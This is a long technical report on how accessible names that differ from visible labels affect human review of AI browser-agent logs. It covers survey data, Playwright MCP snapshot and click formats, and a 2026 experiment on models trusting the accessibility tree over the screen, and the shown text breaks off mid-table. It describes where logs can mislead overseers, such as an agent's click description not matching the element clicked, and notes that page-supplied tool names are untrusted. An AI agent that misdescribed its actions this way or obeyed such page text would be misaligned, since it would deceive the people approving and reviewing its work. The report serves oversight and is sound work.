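Someone checking one recorded click would want to know what share of controls have a mismatch. None of the three countries reports this, but the Irish numbers allow a rough estimate. Each review covers 8 to 12 pages or screens, so the 34 reviews cover about 340. The National Disability Authority doesn't count the controls on them, but if each has 50 links, buttons and other controls, the reviewers looked at about 17,000.

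If each of the 60 issues affected one control, the rate would be about 0.35%. This is probably too low, because reviewers record a fault in a shared header, footer or menu once, even if it appears on every page. If all 60 issues were in shared parts that appear on ten pages each, the rate would be about 3.5%.

Small rates like these add up over a long task. If a share r of controls have a mismatch and an agent clicks 20 controls at random, the chance that it clicks at least one with a mismatch is 1 − (1 − r)²⁰, or about 7% at the low rate and 51% at the high one. Agents do not click at random, and a task that stays on one well-made site may have no mismatches at all. But even if a reviewer can safely assume that one particular name contains its label, they should be much less confident that every name in a long log does.

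Public-sector sites may also be more accessible than the sites where agents shop. *The WebAIM Million* (WebAIM, 2025), a yearly survey of a million home pages, found an average of 37 detectable errors on government home pages and 71 on shopping ones. Most of these errors are unrelated to mismatches between names and labels. If mismatches follow the same pattern, which nobody seems to have tested, the inspectors' figures are too low for online shops.

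### What the large surveys count instead

HTTP Archive (2025) reports that about 28% of buttons on desktop pages and 29% on mobile pages take their accessible name from `aria-label`. Another 9% on desktop and 11% on mobile have no name, and a few percent take theirs from `title` or `value`. The rest, a little over half, presumably get their names mostly from the text inside the button. Such names usually match the visible label, so most mismatches are likely to be among the buttons with an `aria-label`.

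This doesn't mean that 29% of buttons have a mismatch. The share of buttons with a mismatch due to `aria-label` is a × t × c, where:

- a is the share of all buttons that take their name from `aria-label`;
- t is the share of those buttons that also show text;
- c is the share of the buttons with both whose name does not contain the text.

HTTP Archive has measured only a, which is 0.29 on mobile pages. At that value, about 0.3% of buttons have a mismatch if t and c are both 0.1, and about 7% do if both are 0.5.

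The value of t is probably low, because developers mainly need `aria-label` for buttons that show only an icon, which label in name does not cover. HTTP Archive is concerned that more buttons have an `aria-label` and no visible label, because people who use voice input, for example, may not know what to call them. This is a problem for those users, but it does not raise the mismatch rate.

The page-level figures are even less useful for estimating how often names and labels disagree. HTTP Archive's chart shows `aria-label` on 70% of desktop pages and 68% of mobile pages, and `aria-labelledby` on 30% and 29%. A page with one `aria-label` on its menu icon counts the same as a page with two hundred. The ARIA button role appears on 53% of desktop pages and 54% of mobile pages, but it does not set a control's name.

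About 35% of input fields on mobile pages take their name from a `label` element and 25% from placeholder text, while another 25% have no name. Placeholder text is visible only while the field is empty. Once someone types "kettle" into a box with the placeholder "Search products", the screen shows "kettle", but the field's name is still "Search products". A reviewer who compares the log with a later screenshot will not find "Search products" on the screen, even though the log is correct.

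Image links can have names that visitors would not recognise. HTTP Archive found that about 8.5% of images' alternative texts end in a file extension such as `.jpg`, usually because authoring software inserts the file name. If a link consists only of such an image, an agent's log may record a click on "banner2.jpg". This is a mismatch if the image shows words such as "Summer sale", but an automated survey can't count it without reading the words in the image.

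### More ARIA and more errors

WebAIM counted nearly 106 ARIA attributes per home page in 2025, 18.5% more than a year earlier and almost five times as many as in 2019. About 25 of them were `aria-label`, `aria-labelledby` or `aria-describedby`, 28% more than a year earlier. Not all of these 25 set names, because `aria-describedby` sets a control's description. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Cutmore, 2026) reports over 133 ARIA attributes per page, about a quarter more than in 2025.

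Web authors therefore have more and more chances to give a control the wrong name, though they may not be doing so more often. In 2025, home pages with ARIA averaged 57 detectable errors, compared with 27 for those without it. WebAIM cautions that ARIA did not necessarily cause the additional errors, since the pages that use it are also more complex.

Even if ARIA did cause them, few of the additional errors could be mismatches. Six faults make up 96% of everything WebAIM detected:

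- text with too little contrast;
- images without alternative text;
- form fields without labels;
- empty links;
- empty buttons;
- pages that do not declare their language.

A mismatch is none of these. The average page had 51 errors, so all other faults together come to only about two per page.

Recent bad news about accessibility in general also doesn't show whether names have moved closer to labels or further away. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of errors per home page rose to 56.1 in the 2026 survey. Ott's *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026) reports that the share of home pages with a detectable WCAG failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, a change that Ott thinks a statistician would put down to normal variation.

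WebAIM also looks only at home pages. A shop's home page is mostly banners, product links and a search box. The controls an agent uses to buy something, such as the size and quantity selectors, delivery options and "Place order" button, are mostly on other pages. HTTP Archive includes secondary pages, but a crawler that only loads pages is unlikely to reach a checkout, which usually appears only after a product is in the basket.

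### How to measure the missing rate

A researcher could begin with data that HTTP Archive already has. Tune The Web's *What do Lighthouse Scores look like across the web?* shows how to query Lighthouse scores for all the sites in the September 2020 crawl. A similar query could count the mismatch audit's passes and failures, if HTTP Archive stores them. The researcher would have to leave out pages the audit doesn't apply to, such as those where no button or link has both visible text and an ARIA label, because counting them as passes would understate the failure rate.

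The result would be a share of pages. To get a share of controls, the researcher would need a new scan, because Lighthouse lists the elements that fail an audit but not those that pass. The scan would load each page in a browser and save the visible text and accessible name of every control. It should include form fields and buttons with hidden text, which the automated rules skip. The researcher could then run W3C's word-by-word test on the saved pairs.

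People would still have to compare some of the flagged and unflagged controls with screenshots, because software can confuse an icon with a word. If the software flags a share f of all controls, and mismatches really exist in a share p of the flagged controls and a share q of the unflagged ones, the true rate is fp + (1 − f)q. For example, if f is 2%, p is 70% and q is 0.5%, the true rate is about 1.9%, and the software has missed about a quarter of the mismatches.

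If the true rate of disagreement is about 2%, a researcher would need to check about 3,000 controls by hand to estimate it to within half a percentage point, assuming that each control is independent of the others. But controls on one site often come from the same template and repeat the same mistake. With 20 controls from each site and a correlation of 0.1 between controls on the same site, the researcher would need 2.9 times as many, or about 8,700 controls from 440 sites.

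A survey's result can depend heavily on whether it counts buttons, pages or sites. Surveys differ widely even on buttons without names, which software can detect far more easily than mismatches. HTTP Archive finds that 9% to 11% of buttons have no name, WebAIM finds empty buttons on 29.6% of home pages, and WCAG Repair finds nameless buttons on 6.5% of sites. Part of the gap comes from different samples, since WCAG Repair scans many small businesses. WCAG Repair also describes its percentages as lower bounds. But the share of buttons and the share of pages would differ even if all the surveys scanned the same sites.

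A survey would probably be most useful to people who review agents' logs if it counted clicks. A researcher could collect logs of completed tasks that include a screenshot from just before each click, and check whether the recorded name contained the text on the control. A mismatch on a "Place order" button would then count every time an agent clicked it, but one on a footer link that no agent opens would not count. The tasks would have to include signing in, filling a basket and checking out, preferably on test accounts that cannot spend money.

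The researcher should also grade each mismatch by how much it would mislead someone reading the log. An extra "the" in a name is harmless, but the name "PDF" on a control labelled "Apply now" hides what the agent did. The Irish total would count each of these as one issue.

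## Labels left in another language or an old state

Many mismatches arise when someone rewrites or translates the visible text but leaves the accessible name unchanged. Mergify's *aria labels are dead weight*, a post on the software company's engineering blog, gives the example of a button that reads "See scheduled freeze reference" but still has the accessible name "Learn more".

Translation can cause this mismatch across a whole site. Roselli (2019), in *aria-label Does Not Translate*, notes that companies that pay for translation often forget to send the translators the text in ARIA attributes. The translated site then has visible text in one language and some accessible names in another.

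### Hidden English on 120,000 sites

*Not All Visitors are Bilingual* (Bhuiyan, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how common labels left in another language are on sites that don't use the Latin alphabet. Its dataset, LangCrUX, has 10,000 popular sites for each of 12 countries, each paired with one language, such as Bangla in Bangladesh, Hindi in India and Thai in Thailand. A language qualified only if the researchers could find 10,000 sites with at least half of their visible text in it, which ruled out Tamil and Telugu.

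The researchers took the sites from Google's Chrome User Experience Report, which ranks sites by the activity of real Chrome users. If less than 50% of a site's visible characters were in the expected script, they replaced it with the next site on the list. An automated browser then visited the sites through servers in the relevant country, because many sites give foreign visitors a different version, often in English.

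The crawler collected hidden text from twelve kinds of element. Seven are controls or their labels: buttons, links, form labels, dropdown lists, input buttons, image buttons and the clickable summary line of a collapsible section. The other five are images, SVG drawings, embedded objects, frames and page titles.

Nearly 40% of the sites in Bangladesh and India had no accessibility text, such as `alt` text or an `aria-label`, in the native language. Over 40% had less than a tenth of their accessibility text in the native language, compared with fewer than 10% of sites in Japan and in Israel. English made up 79% of the accessibility text in Bangladesh that the researchers considered informative, the highest share of the 12 countries. On a Bangladeshi government portal for teachers, over 98% of the visible text is in Bangla, but only one of the 79 images with `alt` text has it in Bangla.

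Ordinary audits do not catch text in the wrong language. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested Google's Lighthouse tool on small pages they had built, and all twelve kinds of element passed with text in the wrong language. They then wrote an extension called Kizuki, which checks whether an image's `alt` text is in the same language as the page's visible text. They ran it on 10,000 sites from Bangladesh and Thailand, leaving out sites that already failed for lack of `alt` text. The share of sites with a Lighthouse score above 90 fell from 43% to 15.8%, and the share with a perfect score from 5.6% to 1.8%. Kizuki checks only images, so these results do not show how many buttons or links have names in the wrong language.

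### What the study leaves open about controls

The study also reports that accessibility text was missing from 62% of buttons and 96% of links on the average site. These figures count missing attributes, so they include a button that shows "জমা দিন" ("Submit") and has no `aria-label`, even though the browser uses the visible Bangla text as its name. A high missing rate is therefore mostly good for someone reading a log. On the average site, only about 38% of buttons and 4% of links have separate text that could be in the wrong language, not counting those that take their names from pictures inside them.

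Much of the text in the language figures probably describes images, since more than half of all images had such text. Bhuiyan and colleagues break the languages down by country but not by kind of element. If images supplied 90% of the informative text in Bangladesh, the total could be 79% English even if no control names were English, as long as about 88% of the image text was. It could also be 79% if all control names were English and about 77% of the image text was.

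The filter for informative text removes many typical button names. It discards common actions such as "search" and "close" when they stand alone. It also discards most single words, including "submit", in languages other than Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For summary lines, these two rules removed 83% of the text. The 79% figure therefore leaves out many of the short names that appear most often in agents' logs.

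The study also compares totals for each site, not each control's name with its own label. A site could qualify with 45% of its visible text in English, so some of the English names may belong to buttons with English labels, which are not mismatches. The study is good evidence that hidden text often stays in English on these sites, but it does not give a mismatch rate for controls.

An image's `alt` text affects a log of an agent's actions when the image is a link. In one of the study's examples, the insurer AIA's Hong Kong site shows a picture with Chinese text inviting people to join the company. The picture's `alt` text, apparently a stock-photo caption, is in English and describes a girl and her mother holding a virtual birthday party. If the picture were a link and an agent clicked it, a reviewer would see that caption as the link's name.

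### Translation in the browser

A browser's translation feature can cause the same problem on a page whose names and labels matched when it loaded. A name that comes from a button's content changes with the text, but an `aria-label` changes only if the browser translates that attribute too.

Browsers have been inconsistent in translating these labels. Google announced support in Chrome in 2019, but in March 2023 Roselli found that Chrome left a download button's label in Norwegian after translating the rest of the page. On a German page, Chrome translated most of the labels and Edge translated none. Mozilla's *alt, title and aria attributes not translated* contains a user's report of the same fault in Firefox 118. On a Canadian news site translated into English, a button still had the `aria-label` "Connexion à mon compte" ("Log in to my account").

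The latest published tests appear to be from July 2025. OpenAccess' *Do ARIA attributes get translated?* used a Spanish page built for the test, with a simple example of each attribute. Firefox 140, Safari 18.5 and Chromium 138 (the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome) all translated `aria-label`. Microsoft also builds Edge on Chromium, but OpenAccess did not test Edge separately, so its behavior is less certain.

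Roselli then tried the desktop browsers on three government sites and found that no browser translated a dynamic `aria-label`, one that a script sets or changes while the page is open. Chrome, Edge and Firefox also skipped content that was hidden at the time of translation, such as a closed menu. When a user opens the menu, its text and accessible names are still in the original language, so they match each other but not the rest of the page. Safari could translate between only 21 languages.

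A current browser will probably translate an ordinary `aria-label` that is in the page from the start, but probably not one that a script adds or updates. Online shops and web applications rely heavily on scripts, so labels set by scripts may be common where agents work.

Suppose a Bangla speaker uses browser translation to read an English shopping site and lets an agent work in the same browser. A button on the screen reads "কার্টে যোগ করুন" ("Add to cart"), but a script has given it the English `aria-label` "Add to cart", which the log records. The English name is accurate and may be convenient for a reviewer who reads no Bangla, but the user may not recognise the button from the log, and a reviewer who searches a screenshot for "Add to cart" will not find it.

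To check such a name, the reviewer has to translate the visible label and compare the meanings. W3C's word-by-word test doesn't help, because an English name shares no words with a Bangla label, whether the name is right or wrong. A reviewer who is used to English names on Bangla pages may also overlook a real error. If a site's owner changes a button from the Bangla for "Submit" to the Bangla for "Pay now" but leaves the `aria-label` as "Submit", the reviewer could mistake the error for another missing translation.

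An agent with its own browser usually sees the page untranslated. The name and the label may then match in the agent's browser but both differ from what the user sees in theirs.

### Controls that change state

Section 508 Coordinators' *Changing Content* is a test case for people who check websites against the US federal accessibility rules. It has a button that switches between "subscribe" and "subscribed" when pressed. A script changes the text and the background colour but not the `aria-label`. Testers should fail the page under the WCAG criterion on names, roles and states. They have to press the button to find the fault, so a survey that only loads pages would probably miss it.

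A download page might have a button whose visible text and `aria-label` are both "Pause". When an agent clicks it, the download stops and the text changes to "Resume", but the `aria-label` stays the same. If the agent clicks again, the download resumes, but the log shows two clicks on "Pause". A reviewer could easily conclude that the first click failed and that the download is now paused. If the reviewer knows that every click worked and reversed the state, an even number of clicks means that the download is back in its original state.

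The stale name can also mislead the agent. If a user asks it to make sure the download is paused, and the download already is, an agent that reads only the accessibility tree may see "Pause", click it and resume the download. The log will then show an action that seems to follow the instruction exactly. A new snapshot would not prevent this, because the browser still computes the old name. It would help if the page had changed after the last snapshot and the browser had updated the name.

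A name that stays the same can still be correct. W3C's *Button Pattern* describes two correct designs for a mute button. In one, the name is always "Mute" and the attribute `aria-pressed` becomes true when the sound is off. In the other, the name changes from "Mute" to "Unmute" and the button has no `aria-pressed`. If a log records the pressed state as well as the name, a reviewer who sees two clicks on "Mute" can tell that the first turned the sound off and the second turned it on. If the log keeps only names, the reviewer cannot tell whether the label was stale.

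Some developers combine the two designs. If both the name and the state change, the snapshot shows "Unmute, pressed", which could mean the sound is off or someone has just turned it back on. If the visible text changes to "Unmute" but the name stays "Mute" with a correct pressed state, the log is still clear, although the name fails the Label in Name criterion.

Large companies make such mistakes too. In the iOS 14.3 Music app, Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, announced the full-screen player's Pause button as "Play" while music was playing. *VoiceOver incorrectly speaks Pause button as Play on the expanded mini player*, a bug report on AppleVis, a site for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, describes the fault. Apple fixed it in iOS 14.5.

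Ready-made components can prevent outdated labels on many sites at once. The play button in Video.js, a web video player, switches its own `aria-label` between "Play" and "Pause", according to the player's *play button* documentation. Developers who build their own player have to write the code for that update themselves.

A picture can also change while its text alternative stays the same. W3C's *Technique F20* gives the example of a sales chart that shows October's results while its text alternative still describes September's. In a shop's rotating banner, a script may replace one offer's picture with another's and leave the `alt` text unchanged. If the banner is a link, the log will contain the name of an offer that was no longer on the screen when the agent clicked.

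Even if the developer updates the name, some programs may not receive the change. Roselli's *Be Careful with Dynamic Accessible Names* (2020) describes tests in which a script renamed controls as the user moved away from them. The screen readers VoiceOver (Apple) and Narrator (Microsoft) handled the changes well, but JAWS, used with Chrome, mostly kept announcing the old name of a button that took its name from a picture. Those versions are six years old, but agents that read the accessibility tree through the operating system, as screen readers often do, might still get an older name than agents that read it directly from the browser.

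### Sites with accessibility overlays

An accessibility overlay is a script that site owners add to their pages to repair accessibility faults. It runs in the visitor's browser. The company accessiBe advertised that its overlay, accessWidget, would write accurate `alt` text, adjust menus and buttons, and rescan each site every 24 hours. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company's claims were false or unsupported.

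The FTC's *Complaint* lists wrong names and states on sites that ran the overlay. A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. Some button labels wrongly indicated whether a menu was open or closed. On a restaurant's site, a screen reader announced the dessert tab as selected while the page described appetizers. The `alt` text for pictures of filet mignon and bison included "Brown bread on white ceramic plate".

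The complaint does not establish that the overlay wrote each of these texts, and the sites' own developers may have written some. But it reports that accessiBe's own testers found errors, including inaccurate labels, roles and `alt` text, on nearly all the sites they tested with the overlay. The FTC later issued a final order that requires the company to pay $1 million and restricts its claims about WCAG compliance.

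An overlay's names can also become stale. If the overlay corrects names only during a daily scan, a name could be wrong for up to a day after the site's owner changes the button. The overlay's changes are temporary and don't alter the site's own code, so a reviewer who cannot find a recorded name in the site's source files should check whether the page was running an overlay when the agent visited.

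## What a Playwright MCP record says about a click

Microsoft's Playwright MCP lets a language model operate a browser through text. Playwright is a library for automating browsers, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect models to outside tools. According to Playwright's overview, the server works on the page's accessibility tree, "not pixels". A log of its work therefore consists mostly of names and element references. Details of the log's format determine whether a reviewer can later discover that a button named "Log in" was visibly labeled "Sign in".

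### From snapshot to click

Playwright's *Getting Started* describes a four-step cycle in which the agent opens a page, receives a snapshot, acts on an element through its reference and receives a new snapshot. The standard example is a to-do list. The first snapshot has a text box named "What needs to be done?" with the reference `e5`. The agent types "Buy groceries" into `e5` and submits it. The next snapshot has a new list item with a checkbox and the text "Buy groceries", and a footer that reads "1 item left".

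A line for a control gives its role, then its name in quotation marks, then its states and reference in square brackets, as in `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`. The element's own text, if the snapshot includes it, comes after a colon.

The to-do list contains mismatches. When it has two items, "Buy groceries" and "Water flowers", both checkboxes have the name "Toggle Todo", which contains neither label. A reviewer who reads that the agent clicked "Toggle Todo" cannot tell which item it ticked off without checking the snapshot, where the line after the clicked checkbox, `e10`, is "Buy groceries". The snapshot after the click gives some confirmation, since it should show that checkbox as checked and one item left.

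According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, a reference is unique only within one snapshot and remains valid until the page changes. In the documentation's examples, the footer is `e12` when the list has one item and `e18` when it has two. A reviewer should look up a reference in the last snapshot before the click, because `e12` may refer to a different element elsewhere in the log.

If the model uses a reference that is not in the current snapshot, the tool returns an error and suggests taking a new snapshot. A button whose text has just changed can still have its reference in the current snapshot, so a click on it may still go through.

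The log may also lack a complete snapshot from just before the click. Most of the tools return one after each action, but an operator can turn this off with `--snapshot-mode=none`. The model can also request only part of the tree, or search it with `browser_find`, which returns only the matching lines and a little context. Mintlify's *What are Accessibility Snapshots?*, a guide to an earlier version, describes a default mode that returns only what has changed since the last snapshot. In a log from that mode, the line for a button may appear many steps before the click.

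### The model's description of the button

A click command can include a plain-language description of the element to be clicked. Glama's *browser_click*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, lists the command's parameters as of June 2026. The only required one is `target`, which identifies the element. The optional `element` parameter holds the description, which according to the documentation is used to obtain permission to act. For example, a code editor could show this description to the user and ask for approval.

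The parameters have changed over time. Older versions, such as a copy listed on Glama, required both `element` and `ref`. In April 2026, Playwright's *Interaction* listed only `ref` for a click, and the current documentation uses `target`. The same click can therefore appear in a log in any of these forms:

- `browser_click { element: "Log in button", ref: "e12" }`
- `browser_click { ref: "e12" }`
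- `browser_click { target: "e12" }`

A missing description may only reflect the version of the tool, so it is not a sign that the model was hiding something.

Nothing in the documentation suggests that the server compares the description with the element. In another copy of the tool on Glama, the command's code finds the element by its reference, then generates and runs Playwright code to click it. If the model wrote "Cancel button" but gave the reference of a "Delete account" button, the tool would presumably click "Delete account", while a user who saw only the description would think they had approved a click on "Cancel".

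A correct description is still weak evidence of what the screen showed, because the model can take its words from several places. In a 2025 walkthrough by Playwright, the user types "Sign in", and the agent takes a snapshot and clicks GitHub's "Sign in" button. If the button's accessible name had been "Log in", the model might still have called it the "Sign in button", using the user's words. If the user had worded the request differently, the model might have copied "Log in" from the snapshot.

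The target can be more informative when it is a selector, an expression that finds an element by its properties, instead of a reference. The selector `text=Sign in` matches text on the page, while `getByRole('button', { name: 'Sign in' })` matches a button with that accessible name. Only the text selector finds the example button, whose `aria-label` is "Log in". A successful click with `text=Sign in` therefore shows that the page contained those words, though they could have been off-screen. Selectors are probably uncommon in these records because Playwright recommends references.

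### Whether the snapshot includes the replaced text

When `aria-label` replaces a button's text, a snapshot could print the name alone or the name and the text inside. Playwright's documentation has no example of this case, but it has similar ones. In Playwright's *Snapshot testing*, a text box whose `aria-label` is "Email" appears as `textbox "Email" [invalid]: not-an-email`, with both its name and its contents. Another example has a link named "Star microsoft/playwright on GitHub" with no text after it, although GitHub buttons of this type normally show only "Star". But that example is a test template, and templates may leave out an element's contents.

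In Microsoft's source code, the change that introduced the format in version 1.49 includes a list of 37 roles, such as button, link and checkbox, whose contents the snapshot does not list. If an element with one of these roles had a name, the snapshot printed the name and skipped the text inside, which it used only if there was no name. The example button would have appeared as `button "Log in"`, without the text "Sign in".

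Playwright has since changed this code. Docs.rs' *browser-use 0.2.3* contains a script from a separate browser-automation library, whose developers based it on Playwright's snapshot code. For each element, the script does the following:

1. It works out the name, which for the example button is "Log in".
2. It collects the text inside the element, here "Sign in", and tidies the spaces.
3. It removes this text if it is the element's only content and is identical to the name.

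The script keeps both "Sign in" and "Log in" because they differ. For an ordinary button with no `aria-label`, the name and the inner text are both "Sign in", so the script drops the second copy.

Glama's *Playwright Accessibility Snapshot Format*, a developer's notes on Playwright's own source code, describes a format with room for both texts. If an element contains a single piece of text, Playwright puts it on the same line as the name. The current Playwright MCP therefore very probably prints the example button like this:

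`- button "Log in" [ref=e12]: Sign in`

If so, a line with no text after the name suggests that the button's text matched its name, or that the button had no text, as with an icon button.

The extra text can also help the agent. If a download button has the visible text "Resume" but a stale `aria-label` of "Pause", the snapshot line would be `button "Pause"` followed by "Resume". A model that reads the whole line could notice the conflict before it clicks.

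The browser keeps both the accessible name and the visible label. *Weird bug in both JAWS and NVDA (maybe)*, Green's message to WebAIM's mailing list, describes a test of a button with the `aria-label` "foo" and a heading inside it that reads "bar". Chrome's accessibility tree listed the button's name as "foo" but also contained "bar". The screen reader NVDA announced "button foo", while JAWS announced "heading level three button bar". Recording tools can likewise record different text for the same page.

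### Names that the tool computes itself

The code in Microsoft's change goes through the DOM and computes each role and name with Playwright's own functions. It does not read the accessibility tree that the browser built, although Playwright describes its snapshots as the page's accessibility tree. The developer's notes on Glama describe the later version in the same way. This helps with timing, because the tool computes the names when it takes the snapshot and does not depend on the browser to pass updates to another program. But a fault in Playwright's functions could put a name in the log that no screen reader would announce.

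The script on Docs.rs can record a mismatch that doesn't exist on the site. It checks a button's `title` before its text, the reverse of W3C's order, so it would name a "Sign in" button "Log in" if that were its tooltip. Playwright does not necessarily share this fault, but a reviewer who finds an odd name should check it in a browser before concluding that the site has a mismatch.

### Differences the snapshot does not reveal

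A button can contain text that doesn't appear on the screen. If a button shows "Sign in" but also contains the off-screen words "to your business account", its accessible name and its inner text are both "Sign in to your business account". Because the two match, the snapshot prints the phrase only once, and a reviewer can't tell from it that the button shows only "Sign in".

Text hidden from assistive technology is easier to detect. According to the notes on Glama, snapshots for AI agents include an element if it is visible or exposed to assistive technology. A button that shows "Delete all", with "all" marked `aria-hidden`, should therefore appear with the name "Delete" and the text "Delete all". But Mintlify's guide lists `aria-hidden` elements among those that snapshots leave out, so this may depend on the version.

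Form fields are often easier still, because their labels are usually outside them. If the text "First Name" is beside a box whose `aria-label` is "Your Name", the snapshot should have a line for each. The reviewer has to notice that the two lines belong together, which takes more care in a long form. For words in a picture, the snapshot includes at most the picture's `alt` text.

The record has a smaller gap for states, such as whether a button is pressed. Vitest's *ARIA Snapshots* documents that testing tool's similar format, in which `[pressed]` appears only when a button is pressed. If Playwright does the same, which seems likely, the line `button "Mute"` could describe a toggle that is off or an ordinary button with no state. If the agent clicks it and the next snapshot has `button "Mute" [pressed]`, the reviewer knows that it is a toggle and that the click turned it on.

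### The example button in a log

A fairly complete record of a click on the example button would look like this:

```
- heading "Welcome back" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- button "Log in" [ref=e12]: Sign in

browser_click { element: "Log in button", target: "e12" }

- heading "Your account" [level=1] [ref=e4]
```

The first snapshot contains both the button's accessible name, "Log in", and the text inside it, "Sign in". The command contains the model's description of the button, which here uses the accessible name. The new snapshot suggests that the click worked and that the user is now signed in.

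If the operator saves only the commands, the reviewer sees just "Log in button", a phrase the model wrote, and cannot check it.

The tool's output can contain another copy of the name. Playwright's *Snapshots*, a page about the related command-line tool, says that tool prints generated code after a command. If the code finds the button by its role and name, it will contain "Log in" again, which adds no evidence about what was on the screen.

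### Keeping more evidence

Playwright MCP has several features that can preserve the visible label, but the operator or the model has to use them. GitLink's copy of the project's instructions, *Playwright MCP*, lists a `--save-session` option, which saves a session to the output folder. The command-line tool writes each snapshot to a file with the time in its name, so a reviewer can compare the files from before and after a click. Saved snapshots show the difference between "Log in" and "Sign in" if they include the inner text.

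Reviewers need a screenshot to detect words in a picture or text that is off-screen. The screenshot tool is always available, but the server does not take a screenshot automatically before each click. The tools for recording video and detailed traces are in an optional group that the operator has to switch on. A model uses more resources to read screenshots than text, but an operator could save screenshots for reviewers without giving them to the model.

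To find the right button in a screenshot, the reviewer can use the `boxes` option, which adds each element's position and size to the snapshot. If the line for the example button includes `[box=640,24,88,36]`, the button's top-left corner is 640 pixels from the left of the visible page area and 24 pixels from the top, and the button is 88 pixels wide and 36 high. The reviewer can crop the screenshot to that rectangle and read "Sign in". If the screenshot is at twice the page's scale, the reviewer has to double all four numbers first. This works only if the page did not scroll or change between the snapshot and the screenshot.

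An operator could instead have a program that supervises the agent save the element's `aria-label` and displayed text side by side before each click. The command-line tool's instructions, in Socket's *@playwright/cli*, show how to read an element's `aria-label` through its reference, and Playwright MCP has a similar tool for running a short script on an element. Saving both texts adds a step to every click, but it takes little storage and makes most replaced names easy to find.

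### How other tools record the same buttons

Puppeteer, another browser-automation library, can also summarize the accessibility tree. Its tests, available on Searchfox, check that the summary leaves out text inside controls and gives only the name. By default, Puppeteer treats a control as having no contents if it has a name, can receive keyboard focus and has no other focusable control inside. It would record the example button only as "Log in". Google's Chrome DevTools MCP, which also gives language models control of a browser, uses Puppeteer, so its ordinary snapshots may also leave out this text.

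The Recorder panel in Chrome DevTools, by contrast, records a person's clicks for later replay and can save several selectors for each click in case one stops working. One selector can be based on the accessible name and another on the text, so the recording of a single click may contain both "Log in" and "Sign in". Such a recording is good evidence that the accessible name differs from the visible label.

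WebArena, a set of websites on which researchers test agents, shortens its text version of the accessibility tree by dropping any line of plain text whose words already appear in one of the lines just above. It would keep the text "Sign in" below a button named "Log in", but not if a heading just above the button read "Sign in to continue".

WebArena's rule also hides when a name adds words to the visible label, which WCAG allows. If a button shows "Delete" but its name is "Delete account", the name contains the inner text, so WebArena removes "Delete" as a repeat. The later Playwright-style code removes the text only if it is identical to the name, so it would keep both. The table compares what each record would contain for two buttons.

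| Record | Shows "Sign in", named "Log in" | Shows "Delete", named "Delete account" |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright's first snapshot format | Log in | Delete account |
| Current Playwright snapshot (probable) | Log in; Sign in | Delete account; Delete |
| Puppeteer's default summary | Log in | Delete account |
| WebArena's shortened tree, with no repeats nearby | Log in; Sign in | Delete account |
| Chrome's Recorder, if it saves both selectors | Log in; Sign in | Delete account; Delete |

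A developer who wants short logs can therefore remove exact repeats with little loss. Similarly, Vitest prints a text box's grey placeholder text only if it differs from the name. Also removing text that is only part of the name saves a little more space, but the reviewer can then no longer tell which words the author added.

### Text that sites write for agents

Mintlify's guide describes accessible names as "visible labels", which is usually right, but an element's accessible name can differ from the label on the screen. A developer who takes the phrase literally may see no reason to save anything but the name.

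Agents also give site owners a new reason to care about accessible names. If a model chooses between buttons by reading a snapshot, a shop may sell more by naming a button "Buy kettle, free delivery" than by leaving it as "Buy". The added words can help blind customers too, if they are true. But sighted staff who check the page will not see them, so they may not notice that the name is out of date once the free delivery offer ends.

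An experimental feature called WebMCP lets a page offer its own tools to the agent. Playwright MCP adds `webmcp_` to the front of each such tool's name. Playwright warns users to treat the tools' names, descriptions and results as untrusted, because the page supplies them. The page also supplies accessible names, so the same caution makes sense for the quoted text in a snapshot. If an agent places an order through one of these tools, the log may show no button, only the name the site gave the tool.

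## An experiment on whether agents follow the screen or the tree

An agent that receives both a snapshot and a screenshot has two descriptions of each control. If a button shows "Sign in" but the snapshot has "Log in", the model may rely on either label. A reviewer needs to know which, because the model's account of a click is independent evidence about the screen only if it came from the screenshot.

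An experiment published in July 2026 tested whether seven models follow the screen or the tree. When the researchers changed a piece of text in a page's snapshot, the models often reported the changed text as what the screen showed, even though they could read the screen correctly. The researchers also tested four of the models on cases from live websites. These models almost never made this mistake when the difference came from a real `aria-label`, but often did when the snapshot was slightly out of date.

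### How the test cases work

Each of the 735 test cases is a question about one element on a screen, with two answers to choose from. The model picks one, and a program checks whether it is correct.

In one case, an element reads "Reservations" in the screenshot of a web page, but the researchers changed its text in the snapshot to "Budget Truck". The experiment treats the screen as the truth, so the correct answer is "Reservations". A model that answers "Budget Truck" has followed the snapshot.

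The cases come from websites, phones and desktop programs:

- 120 pieces of text on web pages;
- 50 icons, switches and similar items in Android apps;
- 60 toolbar elements in desktop programs;
- 250 entries in the structure of Android screens that CLAY, a set of human annotations, marks as invalid or background;
- 30 visible Android elements, for comparison;
- 225 differences that the researchers found on live websites and did not edit.

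The researchers changed only one source at a time. A model received the screenshot alone, the snapshot alone, both in agreement, or both with one altered. Comparing its answers shows which source they came from. The researchers also redrew the correct text on the screenshot as a check, and the models still answered correctly at least 99% of the time, so editing the image did not in itself confuse them.

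Two annotators checked the correct answers against the screenshots, without seeing the snapshots. Each agreed with 94% of the answers for web text. Some annotators were language models, but people checked the 250 Android entries and found that only 114 were definitely absent from the screen. The researchers scored only those 114.

### Two measures

The structure-following rate is the share of test cases in which a model gives the snapshot's value when the screenshot shows a different one. A model could have a high rate only because it cannot read the screenshot.

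The Perception-Fusion Gap rules out that explanation because it covers only the cases that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. It measures how often the model switches to the snapshot's value in those cases when it gets both sources.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 cases correctly from the screenshot alone. When given both the screenshot and the snapshot, it chooses the snapshot's value in 45 of those 90 cases and in 7 of the other 10. Its structure-following rate is 52/100, or 0.52, and its Perception-Fusion Gap is 45/90, or 0.50.

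### Results for edited and unedited pages

The table gives the results for web pages. The first four models have publicly available weights. The other three are OpenAI models, which the researchers did not test on the cases from live sites.

| Model | Structure-following rate, edited text | Perception-Fusion Gap, edited text | Structure-following rate, real `aria-label` differences | Structure-following rate, stale snapshots |
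|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
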